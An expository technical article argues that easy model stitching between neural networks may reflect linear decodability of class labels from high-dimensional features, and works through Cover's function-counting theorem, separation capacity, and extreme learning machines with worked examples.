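# Linear Decodability of Random High-Dimensional Features as an Explanation of Easy Model Stitching

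## What stitching is and why its success needs explaining

Model stitching is a way of comparing two neural networks. An experimenter cuts each network at an intermediate layer, joins the lower part of one to the upper part of the other through a small trainable map, and measures how well the hybrid performs. If the hybrid performs about as well as the originals, many researchers conclude that the two networks represent the world in similar ways.

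A rival explanation for classification tasks is that the trained map between two networks recovers each input's correct label, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph, from the first network and supplies it to the second in a form that leads to the right answer. This could work even if the networks had nothing else in common. A linear formula can often recover the label from a long enough list of numbers computed from the input, even when the numbers come from units with random, untrained weights.

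*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced model stitching and nicknamed the stitched networks "Franken-CNNs". *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) independently revived the method.

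### The stitched network

A feedforward neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's outputs for an input $x$ are its activations, and they form a vector $\varphi(x)$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, with one coordinate for each of the layer's $d$ units. The function $\varphi$ is the network's representation at that layer. The vectors can be very long. The last block of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers, or channels, at each position, for a total of 100,352 numbers per image.

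Now take two trained networks, $A$ and $B$. Write $B_{\le m}$ for the first $m$ layers of $B$, and $A_{>\ell}$ for the layers of $A$ that come after layer $\ell$. The stitched network is

$$F(x) = A_{>\ell}\big(S(B_{\le m}(x))\big).$$

Network $B$, which supplies the representation, is the sender, and network $A$, whose upper layers produce the output, is the receiver. These terms follow Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) in *Model Stitching*. In most experiments the two networks have the same architecture and are cut at the same depth.

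The map $S$ is called the connector, or stitching layer. It is linear or affine, so $S(h) = Mh + b$ for a matrix $M$ and a vector $b$. In convolutional networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same small matrix to the channels at every position and does not mix information between positions. With 64 channels on each side, the matrix has 4,096 entries. Researchers restrict the connector in this way because one with enough capacity could learn the task by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the sender.

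The experimenter freezes the sender and the receiver and trains only the connector. In task-loss training, labelled inputs pass through the whole stitched network, and gradient descent adjusts the connector to make the final answers correct. Bansal and colleagues used the true labels as targets. Csiszárik and colleagues mostly used the receiver's own output probabilities, and found that the two choices gave highly correlated results. A separate procedure, direct matching, requires the connector to reproduce the activations that the receiver would have computed for the same image, but task-loss training doesn't require this with either kind of target.

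The stitching penalty expresses the result as a single number. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate on the task, the penalty is

$$\min_{S}\ \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell} \circ S \circ B_{\le m}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A),$$

the lowest error that any permitted connector achieves, minus the receiver's own error. A receiver with 5% error whose stitched version has 7% error has a penalty of two percentage points. The penalty can also be negative, when the sender's layers serve the task better than the layers they replace. In practice no one finds the exact minimum. Bansal and colleagues fit the connector on the training images and then estimate the penalty on separate test images, a detail that matters a good deal below.

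### How well it works

Connecting the lower layers of one network directly to the upper layers of another fails even when the two differ only in their random starting weights. Lenc and Vedaldi tried this with AlexNet's upper layers and the lower layers of another classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the error exceeded 99%. With a trained connector, the error fell to 43% at the first convolutional layer, the same as AlexNet's own, 46% at the next three, and 50% at the fifth. When the lower layers came from a network trained to recognise places instead of objects, the error was as low at the first layer but reached 65% at the fifth.

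Bansal and colleagues reported stronger results in 2021. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, starting the two networks in each pair from different random weights. They tried residual networks of several widths and depths, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. Every pair could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about three percentage points. They also stitched ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels, using the self-supervised methods SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, into a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The penalty stayed within about five points at all layers.

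They also varied the quality of the sender. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. A sender trained only to tell animals from objects could replace the first half of a ten-class network's layers with little loss of accuracy. So could a sender trained with half its labels randomised, but not one trained on entirely random labels.

Csiszárik and colleagues found much the same with three convolutional architectures. On ResNet-20, one of the three, stitched networks came close to the receiver's full accuracy at nearly every layer. Their worst case, just after ResNet-20's first convolutional layer, kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy.

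This remains the accepted picture for networks of one architecture, where *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats that a single linear or affine layer often suffices. For large models with different training data and objectives, the result depends much more on how the connector is trained. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2, which learned from images alone, into SigLIP2, which learned from images with text. Both models have 24 layers, and the connector was a small nonlinear network with two layers. On a difficult image classification task, training with the task loss alone reached 68.6% accuracy at layer 22 but only 25.1% at layer 2. When they first trained the connector to reproduce the receiver's final features, accuracy at layer 2 rose to 51.7%. The low score therefore came largely from a hard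 optimisation problem, so a failed stitch is poor evidence that two representations are incompatible.

### The inference to a common representation

Bansal and colleagues described two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network organises its internal representations in its own way, incompatible with the others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. They took their results as quantitative support for the second scenario, and argued that two networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch. This interpretation persists in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), which places stitching within a body of work on representational convergence and notes its extension to large language models.

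Exact equality is too strict a test of whether two networks have the same representation, since the order and scale of a network's units are largely accidents of training. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to fix a family of simple transformations and count two representations as equivalent if a transformation in the family turns one into the other. A shared code, in this sense, is a correspondence between two representations, up to a simple map, that holds for the features of the input in general and not only for the label of one task.

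A pair of bird classifiers shows why the last condition matters. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, imagine one network that identifies birds by shape and another that identifies them by plumage. Both may name the species correctly even though they represent different features. If the shape network has discarded colour, no map of any kind can recover the plumage from its activations.

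Lenc and Vedaldi originally defined equivalence just as strictly, requiring a map $E$ with $\varphi'(x) \approx E\varphi(x)$ for every input $x$. But they trained their connectors on classification error, which only requires the final label to be correct. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that stitching tests for a linear match only in the part of the space that matters for low loss. When they compared a self-supervised and a supervised ResNet-18, centred kernel alignment (CKA, a statistical index of similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match) ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. They concluded that the two networks differ only in directions irrelevant to classification. That may be right, but the content relevant to a ten-class task could be very small, since a choice among ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

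### The rival explanation

Hernandez and colleagues trained sixteen small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of the sender to every block of the receiver rather than only blocks at matching depths. A sender layer fitted nearly all the receiver layers at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to fit only one or two. They suggested, among other explanations, that networks discard information from layer to layer until only the class remains, in which case "the stitch need only make sure that it transfers the class information". They also suspected that connectors were feeding the receiver artificial activations that happened to score well, but their numerical checks were inconclusive.

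Smith and colleagues also stitched together networks trained on entirely different tasks. They attribute such successes largely to clustering, meaning that the sender's activations for one class lie close together and apart from those of other classes, regardless of what information the clusters are based on. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) has since raised a similar doubt, describing task-loss training as potentially "overly forgiving".

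The argument needs three premises:

1. The label is linearly decodable from the sender's activations at the joint.
2. For each class, there is some vector at the joint that the receiver's upper layers map to that class.
3. A linear or affine connector can carry the decoded label to those vectors closely enough for the receiver to give the right answer.

If all three premises hold, a successful stitch exists whether or not the networks share a code. They may still share one, but a low penalty alone does not show that they do.

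Suitable receiver vectors almost always exist, because any image that the receiver classifies correctly produces one at the joint. Other vectors work equally well, including many that no real image produces. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that training with a task loss does generate activations far outside the receiver's normal range.

The connector has to do more, but it plausibly can. One linear step can compute a score for each class, a second can turn those scores into a combination of receiver vectors, and the two steps together amount to a single matrix. But the scores vary from image to image, so the receiver has to correctly classify blends instead of clean examples. A 1×1 convolution also has less freedom than a full matrix over the whole grid.

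Most of the weight falls on decodability. The standard instrument for measuring it is the linear readout, or linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied to every layer of a network in turn. A readout takes the activation vector $h$ of a frozen layer and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ has one row for each class and the softmax function converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Only $W$ and $b$ are trainable. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the readout's error on validation images was 99% at the raw input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last.

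These figures fit the rival explanation at deep joints but count against it at shallow ones, where Bansal and colleagues also found low penalties. Bansal and colleagues had rejected linear readouts as a measure of early layers because the classes are so poorly separated there. The early figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, since Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image before fitting the readout, which discarded all information about position. Even so, a connector at a shallow joint probably cannot extract the finished label and must instead pass on information from which the receiver's remaining layers can compute it. It is less clear that this information must be in a learned common code, because untrained senders also stitch well at the earliest layers.

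### Two senses of "decodable"

Being linearly decodable on the training data is very different from being linearly decodable on new data. The first means that some $W$ and $b$ give the correct label for every example used in the fit. The second means that the same $W$ and $b$ also give the correct label for most examples not used in the fit.

Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs by coin toss and represents each by the 100,352 activations mentioned earlier. If the 1,000 vectors are linearly independent, a linear readout can reproduce every label. On new photographs labeled the same way, it will be right about half the time. Alain and Bengio warned that a readout with too many features may overfit, which makes its training score meaningless, so they preferred the loss on validation data.

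Claims about shared codes have the same problem. Klabunde and colleagues repeat an earlier observation that when a layer has more units than there are inputs in the comparison, all full-rank representations count as equivalent up to an invertible linear map. A perfect match on a small set of inputs is then guaranteed. If the code is shared, the map must also work on inputs that were not used to fit it.

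Since experimenters measure the stitching penalty on test images, the rival explanation requires decodability on new data. High dimension alone does not ensure this. Cover's theorem (1965) counts how many labellings of a given set of points a hyperplane can separate, so it applies only to those points. Results on new data need a further assumption about how the label depends on the input, which the theory of random features as kernels makes precise.

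## Cover's theorem: how many labellings a hyperplane can separate

A linear readout for two classes uses a hyperplane to assign one label to activation vectors on one side and the other label to vectors on the other side. Cover's theorem gives the number of ways hyperplanes can divide a fixed set of points. This number depends only on the number of points and their dimension, so the theorem is an obvious way to test the idea that high dimension alone makes labels readable.

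### The theorem

Take $N$ points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$. In a stitching experiment, each point would be the sender's activation vector for one image, and $d$ would be the number of features. A labelling assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each point, so there are $2^N$ labellings. A vector $w$ defines a hyperplane through the origin, the set of $x$ with $w \cdot x = 0$. The hyperplane separates a labelling if $w \cdot x_i > 0$ for every point labelled $+1$ and $w \cdot x_i < 0$ for every point labelled $-1$.

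The points are in general position if no $d$ of them are linearly dependent. If there are fewer than $d$ points, the whole set must be linearly independent. In the plane, this means no two points lie on the same line through the origin. Random points from a continuous distribution over $\mathbb{R}^d$ are in general position with probability one.

For $N$ points in general position, the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

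$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

We can check the formula in the plane by rotating $w$ through a full circle. The sign of $w \cdot x_i$ changes twice for each point, and in general position no two points change sign at the same angle. The $2N$ changes therefore divide the circle into $2N$ arcs, each with its own labelling, which matches the formula's $2(1 + (N-1)) = 2N$. For four points, 8 of the 16 labellings are separable.

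Cover proved the theorem in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a technical report for the US Air Force, a year before the journal article that made it famous. He credited the count to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli, who had worked out how many regions $N$ hyperplanes through the origin cut a space into. Counting the labellings a hyperplane can separate is an equivalent problem, because each data point $x_i$ defines a hyperplane in the space of weight vectors, with $w \cdot x_i$ positive on one side and negative on the other. Each region between these hyperplanes contains the weight vectors for one labelling.

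Practical readouts have a bias $b$, so the hyperplane need not pass through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every data point turns the bias into one more weight, so the theorem applies with $d+1$ in place of $d$. With hundreds of features, the difference is negligible.

### The proof

The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, splits it into two cases. Suppose some hyperplane separates a given labelling of the first $N$ points, and we then add a new point $x_{N+1}$. Many other hyperplanes separate the same labelling, because $w$ can move slightly without changing the sign of any $w \cdot x_i$.

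- If one of these hyperplanes passes exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on the positive side and the opposite tilt puts it on the negative side. The old labelling then extends to two separable labellings of the $N+1$ points.
- If none of them passes through the new point, they all have it on the same side, and the old labelling extends to only one.

To see why every separating hyperplane in the second case puts the new point $x_{N+1}$ on the same side, suppose that $w$ and $w'$ both separate the old labelling but put $x_{N+1}$ on opposite sides. Then some weighted average of $w$ and $w'$ has zero inner product with $x_{N+1}$. This average still separates the old points, because averaging numbers of the same sign preserves that sign. It therefore defines a separating hyperplane through the new point, which the second case rules out.

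It follows that $C(N+1,d)$ equals $C(N,d)$ plus the number of old labellings that a hyperplane through the new point can separate. Such a hyperplane has $w \cdot x_{N+1} = 0$, which confines $w$ to a subspace of $d-1$ dimensions. Only the part of each $x_i$ that lies in this subspace affects the sign of $w \cdot x_i$. The task is now to separate $N$ projected points in $d-1$ dimensions. The projected points are again in general position, so there are $C(N,d-1)$ such labellings, and

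$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

A single point has two separable labellings in any dimension, so $C(1,d) = 2$. In one dimension only the sign of $w$ matters, so $C(N,1) = 2$. These starting values and the recurrence determine every other value. The formula matches the starting values, and it satisfies the recurrence because $\binom{N}{k} = \binom{N-1}{k} + \binom{N-1}{k-1}$. For four points in the plane, the recurrence gives $C(4,2) = C(3,2) + C(3,1) = 6 + 2 = 8$, as before.

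### The threshold at $N = 2d$

When $N \le d$, the sum in the formula includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{N-1}$, so all $2^N$ labellings are separable. For larger $N$, the separable share $C(N,d)/2^N$ is the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. In ten dimensions it falls as follows:

| Points $N$ | Separable labellings | All labellings | Share |
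|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 29,826 | 32,768 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 32,979,092 | 1,073,741,824 | 0.03 |

The share is exactly one half at $N = 2d$ in every dimension, because $2d-1$ tosses always give either at most $d-1$ heads or at most $d-1$ tails, never both, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

Cover also considered points that arrive one after another with random labels. The number of points that remain separable before the first failure has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get $d$ heads, so its mean and median are both $2d$. He called $2d$ the separating capacity, which is two random points per adjustable weight. This agreed with earlier experiments by Koford and Brown on adaptive threshold units, devices that compute a weighted sum and output its sign.

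In high dimensions the fall is abrupt. Orhan replaces the binomial terms with a normal distribution, which gives

$$\frac{C(N,d)}{2^N} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{2d-N}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 512 dimensions, the threshold is 1,024 points. The separable share is about 98% at 960 points and under 3% at 1,088.

In *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) generalize the threshold by defining the separation capacity of a feature map as the largest $N$ such that, for almost every choice of $N$ inputs, at least half of the labellings are separable. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest $N$ for which at least one set of $N$ inputs has all its labellings separable. For hyperplanes through the origin, the capacity is $2d$ and the VC dimension is $d$.

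### Moving data below the threshold

A nonlinear map into more dimensions can bring data from above the threshold to below it. The map uses $d$ functions $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_d$ of the input to replace each point $x$ with the vector $\varphi(x) = (\varphi_1(x), \dots, \varphi_d(x))$. A hyperplane in the new space corresponds to the surface $w \cdot \varphi(x) = 0$ in the original space, which may be curved. If the new vectors are in general position, such surfaces can separate exactly $C(N,d)$ labellings, where $d$ is now the number of functions, not the dimension of the original input.

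The four corners of a square, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, are a small example. With a bias, each corner becomes a vector $(1, x, y)$ in three dimensions, and $C(4,3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings are separable. The other two labellings give one label to a pair of opposite corners and the other label to the remaining pair, and no straight line can separate the two pairs. Adding the product $xy$ as a fourth coordinate makes the four vectors linearly independent, so all 16 labellings become separable. The sign of $xy$ alone is enough to separate the two pairs of opposite corners.

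Cover worked this out for polynomials. A polynomial of degree at most $r$ in $m$ variables has $\binom{m+r}{r}$ coefficients, and the surfaces these polynomials define have a capacity of twice that number. In ten dimensions, quadratic surfaces have 66 coefficients and a capacity of 132. Hyperplanes through the origin can separate only 3% of the labellings of 30 points there. Quadratic surfaces can separate all of them if the 30 vectors of quadratic terms are linearly independent.

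A layer of a neural network is also a map of this kind, with one function per unit. The theorem holds wherever the functions come from, so if 512 units with random weights and 512 trained units both put the data in general position, the number of separable labellings is the same. To that extent the theorem supports the rival explanation of stitching, since a readout from a wide random layer can reproduce any labels on a small enough set of images. When $N \le d$, the readout can also match arbitrary numerical targets. Extreme learning machines use this to solve directly for their output weights.

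The map has to be nonlinear, because a linear map from ten dimensions into a thousand leaves the data in a ten-dimensional subspace, where the capacity is still 20 points.

### Real readouts compared with the threshold

The sets of images in stitching experiments are usually not small in this sense. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the last block of a ResNet-18 provides 512 features per image after averaging each channel over the grid. The ratio $N/d$ is about 98, far above the threshold of 2. The formula gives roughly $2^{4108}$ separable labellings out of $2^{50000}$, so a labelling chosen at random has practically no chance of being separable.

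The conclusion carries over to CIFAR-10, although the theorem concerns two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. If a ten-class readout classifies every training image correctly, then for any two classes $i$ and $j$, the difference between their weight rows, $w_i - w_j$, defines a hyperplane (with a bias) that separates the images of class $i$ from those of class $j$. Two classes together have 10,000 training images, so even for a single pair the ratio is about 20.

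The ratio depends heavily on which features the readout receives:

| Features | Images $N$ | Dimensions $d$ | $N/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layer, channel averages | 50,000 | 64 | 781 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, last block, channel averages | 50,000 | 512 | 98 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layer, all activations | 50,000 | 65,536 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, last block, channel averages | about 1.28 million | 2,048 | 626 |
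| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, last block, all activations | about 1.28 million | 100,352 | 13 |

The third row assumes a ResNet-18 that keeps the full 32 × 32 grid in its early layers, as versions adapted to CIFAR-10 commonly do. It is the only row below the threshold. With 65,536 linearly independent features, a readout could reproduce any labelling of the training set, even a random one.

The usual connector, however, is a 1×1 convolution, which cannot use the early layer in that form because it applies the same weights at all 1,024 positions. If the receiver only averaged the result over the grid, its output would be a linear function of the 64 channel averages, and the ratio would be 781. Actual receivers apply further nonlinear layers, so the final output is not linear in the connector's weights, and Cover's formula does not count the labellings the stitched network can separate. Cover left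 the capacity of networks of threshold units to future work. A 64-by-64 connector with biases has 4,160 parameters. At two labels per parameter, its capacity would be 8,320 labels, about a sixth of the training set, but that rule is not guaranteed to apply here.

Counting alone therefore cannot explain a successful readout from 512 features, let alone a successful stitch through a 1×1 convolution at an early layer. When a linear readout fits most of the 50,000 training labels, with about 98 examples per feature, the labels must be related to the features in a way that arbitrary labels would not be. The relation need not come from training, since random features could have it too.

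The 37steps essay *curse of dimensionality* objects more broadly that this kind of theory treats all labellings as equally probable. In practice, similar images tend to have the same label, and the essay concludes that the theory is almost useless for pattern recognition. The objection is fair if Cover's count is used to forecast accuracy. A readout can do well far above $N = 2d$ if the actual labels are among the few separable ones, and the theory of random-feature kernels gives reasons why they often nearly are. But the count is still useful as a baseline. Below the threshold, a readout would be expected to fit even coin-toss labels perfectly, so a perfect fit to the training labels is no evidence about the features. Far above the threshold, a perfect fit would be very unlikely unless the features and labels were related.

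### What a separating hyperplane settles about new points

Cover also asked when the labels of the training points determine the label of a new one. He called a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training labels puts it in the positive class and another puts it in the negative class. By the argument in the proof above, this happens exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point. There are $C(N,d-1)$ labellings with such a hyperplane, out of $C(N,d)$ separable labellings in total. If every separable labelling is equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is therefore

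$$\frac{C(N,d-1)}{C(N,d)}.$$

In ten dimensions this is 0.87 with 15 training points, 0.65 with 20 and 0.39 with 30. As $d$ grows with the ratio $\beta = N/d$ held fixed, the probability tends to

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta \le 2,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{\beta-1} & \text{if } \beta > 2.\end{cases}$$

The two sums differ only in the last binomial coefficient, which explains both limits. Up to $\beta = 2$, that coefficient is a vanishing fraction of the total, so leaving it out makes almost no difference. Above $\beta = 2$, the last few coefficients dominate, and each is about $d/(N-d) = 1/(\beta-1)$ times the next. Dropping the last one therefore multiplies the whole sum by the same factor.

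This result weakens any explanation of stitching that relies on high dimension alone. Below $N = 2d$, nearly every labelling of the training images is separable, but almost every new image is ambiguous, meaning that some separating hyperplanes give it one label and some the other. The freedom that makes the training images easy to fit therefore does not reduce the stitching penalty on test images. At $N = 3d$, well beyond the threshold, hardly any random labelling is separable in high dimensions, but for those that are, half of all new points are still ambiguous.

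With 50,000 images and 512 features, the limiting formula gives an ambiguous share of about 1%. The readout can still be wrong about the other 99%. All the separating hyperplanes give the same label to an unambiguous point, but that label would be wrong half the time if the labels were coin tosses.

Cover excluded two effects that matter a great deal in practice. One is "bunching according to category", the tendency of points in the same class to lie close together, which is essentially the clustering that Smith and colleagues credit for many successful stitches. The other is the use of training algorithms that place the hyperplane midway between the classes instead of picking a separating hyperplane at random. Because of these effects, a readout can predict new labels well even below $N = 2d$, where most new points are ambiguous in Cover's sense. For example, the trained hyperplane may correctly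 label a new cat image that lies close to the other cats, even though another separating hyperplane would mislabel it.

### Data that are not in general position

Real activations are often not in general position. Images vary in a limited number of ways, such as the position of an object or the lighting, so their activation vectors may lie on or near a set of much lower dimension than the activation space. Cover's count is then an upper limit on the number of labellings a hyperplane can separate.

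*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) bounds the number of separable labellings using two quantities. The rank $r$ is the dimension of the subspace the vectors span. The Kruskal rank $s$ is the largest number such that every choice of $s$ vectors is linearly independent. If $s$ and $r$ are equal and positive, exactly $C(N,s)$ labellings are separable. If $0 < s < r$, the number of separable labellings lies strictly between $C(N,s)$ and $C(N,r)$.

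For example, suppose $v_1, v_2, v_3$ are linearly independent and $v_4 = v_1 + v_2$. Here $r = 3$ and $s = 2$, so the number of separable labellings is between 8 and 14. The first three labels can take any of their eight combinations. In the four combinations where $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same label, $v_4$ must have that label too. In the other four, $v_4$ can have either label. The exact number is therefore $4 + 8 = 12$.

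Linear dependence can only lower the number of separable labellings, so it strengthens the conclusion about CIFAR-10, where a hyperplane already had almost no chance of separating an arbitrary labelling with 512 features. Dependence matters more below the threshold. A layer with 65,536 activations lets a hyperplane separate every labelling of 50,000 images only if the images' activation vectors are linearly independent, and having more activations than images does not ensure this.

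For data spread over a low-dimensional set, Häberle and Bölcskei prove that the separation capacity is

$$2\min_{A}\ \dim \operatorname{span}\, \varphi(A),$$

where $\varphi$ is the feature map and $A$ ranges over all parts of the data set that are not negligibly small. Suppose that each input is a combination of at most $s$ vectors from a fixed basis, as natural images approximately are in a wavelet basis. With no further feature map, the capacity is $2s$, however many dimensions the surrounding space has.

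Capacity depends on the number of dimensions the data span, so data with low intrinsic dimension can still have high capacity. The curve $t \mapsto (t, t^2, \dots, t^d)$ is one-dimensional, but any $d$ distinct points on it (excluding $t = 0$) are linearly independent, so its capacity is $2d$. A straight line through the origin spans only one dimension, so its capacity is 2. A nonlinear feature map can therefore raise the capacity of low-dimensional data by making it span more dimensions.

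This definition is strict because the minimum in the formula makes the capacity depend only on the least favourable part of the data. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Within a small enough region of input space, the same units in a random ReLU layer stay active, so the layer is an affine map there. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so the features from such a region span at most 3,073 dimensions. If the inputs can fall anywhere in pixel space, the capacity in this sense can't exceed 6,146, however wide the layer is. Images scattered over many regions may still have far more separable labellings than that limit suggests.

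The scattering networks in Häberle and Bölcskei's other paper are closer to the untrained convolutional senders that some stitching experiments use. They apply filters that are chosen in advance, not learned, followed by a nonlinearity and often pooling, which summarises neighbouring values. Their outputs can lie in a linear subspace of the feature space, and then the number of features overstates the capacity. Some scattering networks have a low capacity, but high-capacity ones are easy to construct. Capacity depends mainly on how the filters' frequency ranges interact with the nonlinearity, and pooling generally reduces it. Two untrained networks with the same number of features may therefore differ considerably in how many labellings a readout can reproduce.

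The analysis of ambiguity also changes. When the training points and the new point all come from the part of the data whose features span the fewest dimensions, Häberle and Bölcskei recover Cover's limit with that smaller dimension in place of $d$. A readout can then begin to determine new labels with far fewer training images than the limit based on $d$ would require. But if the new point comes from a part of the data whose features extend outside the span of every part present in the training set, it is almost surely ambiguous, however many training points there are. The training labels cannot determine the readout's weights in the missing direction because those weights do not affect any training label.

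## Extreme learning machines: training only the output layer

An extreme learning machine is a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights. Training sets only the output weights, in a single step, by solving a system of linear equations. In stitching terms, the hidden layer is an untrained sender and the output weights are a linear readout. Cover's theorem gives the number of labellings such a readout can reproduce, and the extreme learning machine is a method for computing the readout for a particular labelling.

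*Extreme learning machine* (Huang, Zhu and Siew, 2006) presented the method as a fast alternative to backpropagation, which adjusts every weight in a network through many small steps.

### The algorithm

Take $N$ training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and $d$ hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight vector $w_i$, adds a bias $b_i$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $g$, called the activation function. Huang and colleagues used the sigmoid, $g(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, in their experiments. The algorithm has three steps:

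1. Draw every $w_i$ and $b_i$ at random from a continuous distribution.
2. Compute the matrix $H$ of hidden activations, with one row per training input and one column per unit, so that $H_{ji} = g(w_i \cdot x_j + b_i)$.
3. Write the targets as the rows of a matrix $T$ and compute the output weights $\beta = H^\dagger T$.

The network's outputs on the training inputs are the rows of $H\beta$, so a perfect fit means $H\beta = T$. The matrix $H^\dagger$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of $H$, which equals the inverse when $H$ is square and invertible. With more inputs than units, there is usually no exact solution, and $H^\dagger T$ gives the smallest total squared error. With more units than inputs, there are usually infinitely many exact solutions, and $H^\dagger T$ is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

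For ten classes, $T$ has ten columns, and each row has a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The network predicts the class with the largest output. But the targets can be any numbers. If $T$ held the activations of a receiver network, $\beta$ would be a connector fitted by direct matching. If $H$ were also invertible, this connector would reproduce those activations perfectly on the training images, even though the sender had learned nothing.

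### XOR by hand

The square with corners $(\pm1, \pm1)$, used earlier to illustrate Cover's count, can also illustrate this method. Let the target be $+1$ when the two coordinates have different signs and $-1$ when they have the same sign. This labelling, known as exclusive-or (XOR), is one of the two labellings of the corners that no straight line can separate, so a linear readout of the raw coordinates cannot reproduce it.

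Now add four ReLU units with zero biases and the weights $(2,1)$, $(-1,2)$, $(-2,-1)$ and $(1,-2)$, which stand in for a random draw and keep the arithmetic simple. The first unit computes $\max(0, 2x+y)$, and the others work in the same way. The middle four columns below are the matrix $H$:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
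| $(1,-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| $(-1,1)$ | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| $(-1,-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The determinant of $H$ is 80, so the matrix is invertible and the equations have exactly one solution:

$$\beta = (-0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5).$$

At $(1,1)$, for example, the output is $3(-0.5) + 1(0.5) = -1$, as required.

A different draw might give the weights $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Each unit outputs 2 at one corner and 0 at the other three, so $H$ is twice the identity matrix and $\beta = (-0.5, 0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$. The features and output weights have changed, but the four answers are the same.

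Since both matrices are invertible, a linear map turns the first network's features into the second's exactly at the four corners, but no linear map does so across the whole plane. The function $\max(0, 2x+y)$ has a crease along the line $2x+y=0$, while every linear combination of the second network's features has creases only along the two diagonals. The two sets of features still share the raw coordinates, which can be recovered linearly from either. But two networks can agree on every training answer, and a linear map can even match their features exactly on the training inputs, without the networks having the same features.

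### Why as many units as examples are enough

Huang and colleagues proved an interpolation theorem for the case $d = N$. If the training inputs are all different, the activation function is infinitely differentiable, and the weights and biases come from a continuous distribution, then $H$ is invertible with probability one, so the network can reproduce any targets exactly.

This is correct for the sigmoid. The sigmoid is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so the determinant of $H$ is an analytic function of the weights and biases. The determinant is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Each possible hidden unit contributes a column of $N$ numbers, its outputs on the training inputs. If the determinant were zero everywhere, all these columns would lie in a single subspace with fewer than $N$ dimensions, and even an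 arbitrarily large network could not approximate some targets. That contradicts a theorem of Leshno, cited by Huang and colleagues, that networks with a nonpolynomial activation function can approximate any continuous function.

The original proof used a different argument, which contains a gap. The argument starts from the assumption that the columns are dependent and differentiates the resulting equation repeatedly until there are more equations than unknown coefficients, which the proof treats as a contradiction. Perfilieva, Madrid and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework of the Extreme Learning Machine*, pointed out that a system with more equations than unknowns may still have a solution. For instance, the identity $\cos 2x = \cos^2 x - \sin^2 x$ still holds after any number of differentiations.

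The theorem is also false as worded, since a constant function is infinitely differentiable and makes all entries of $H$ equal. Squaring is another counterexample, because with a single input variable $(wx+b)^2$ is always a combination of $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, so $H$ never has rank above three. Some of the other counterexamples from Perfilieva and colleagues are weaker, such as two units that happen to receive identical weights. This event has probability zero, so it doesn't contradict a claim that holds "with probability one".

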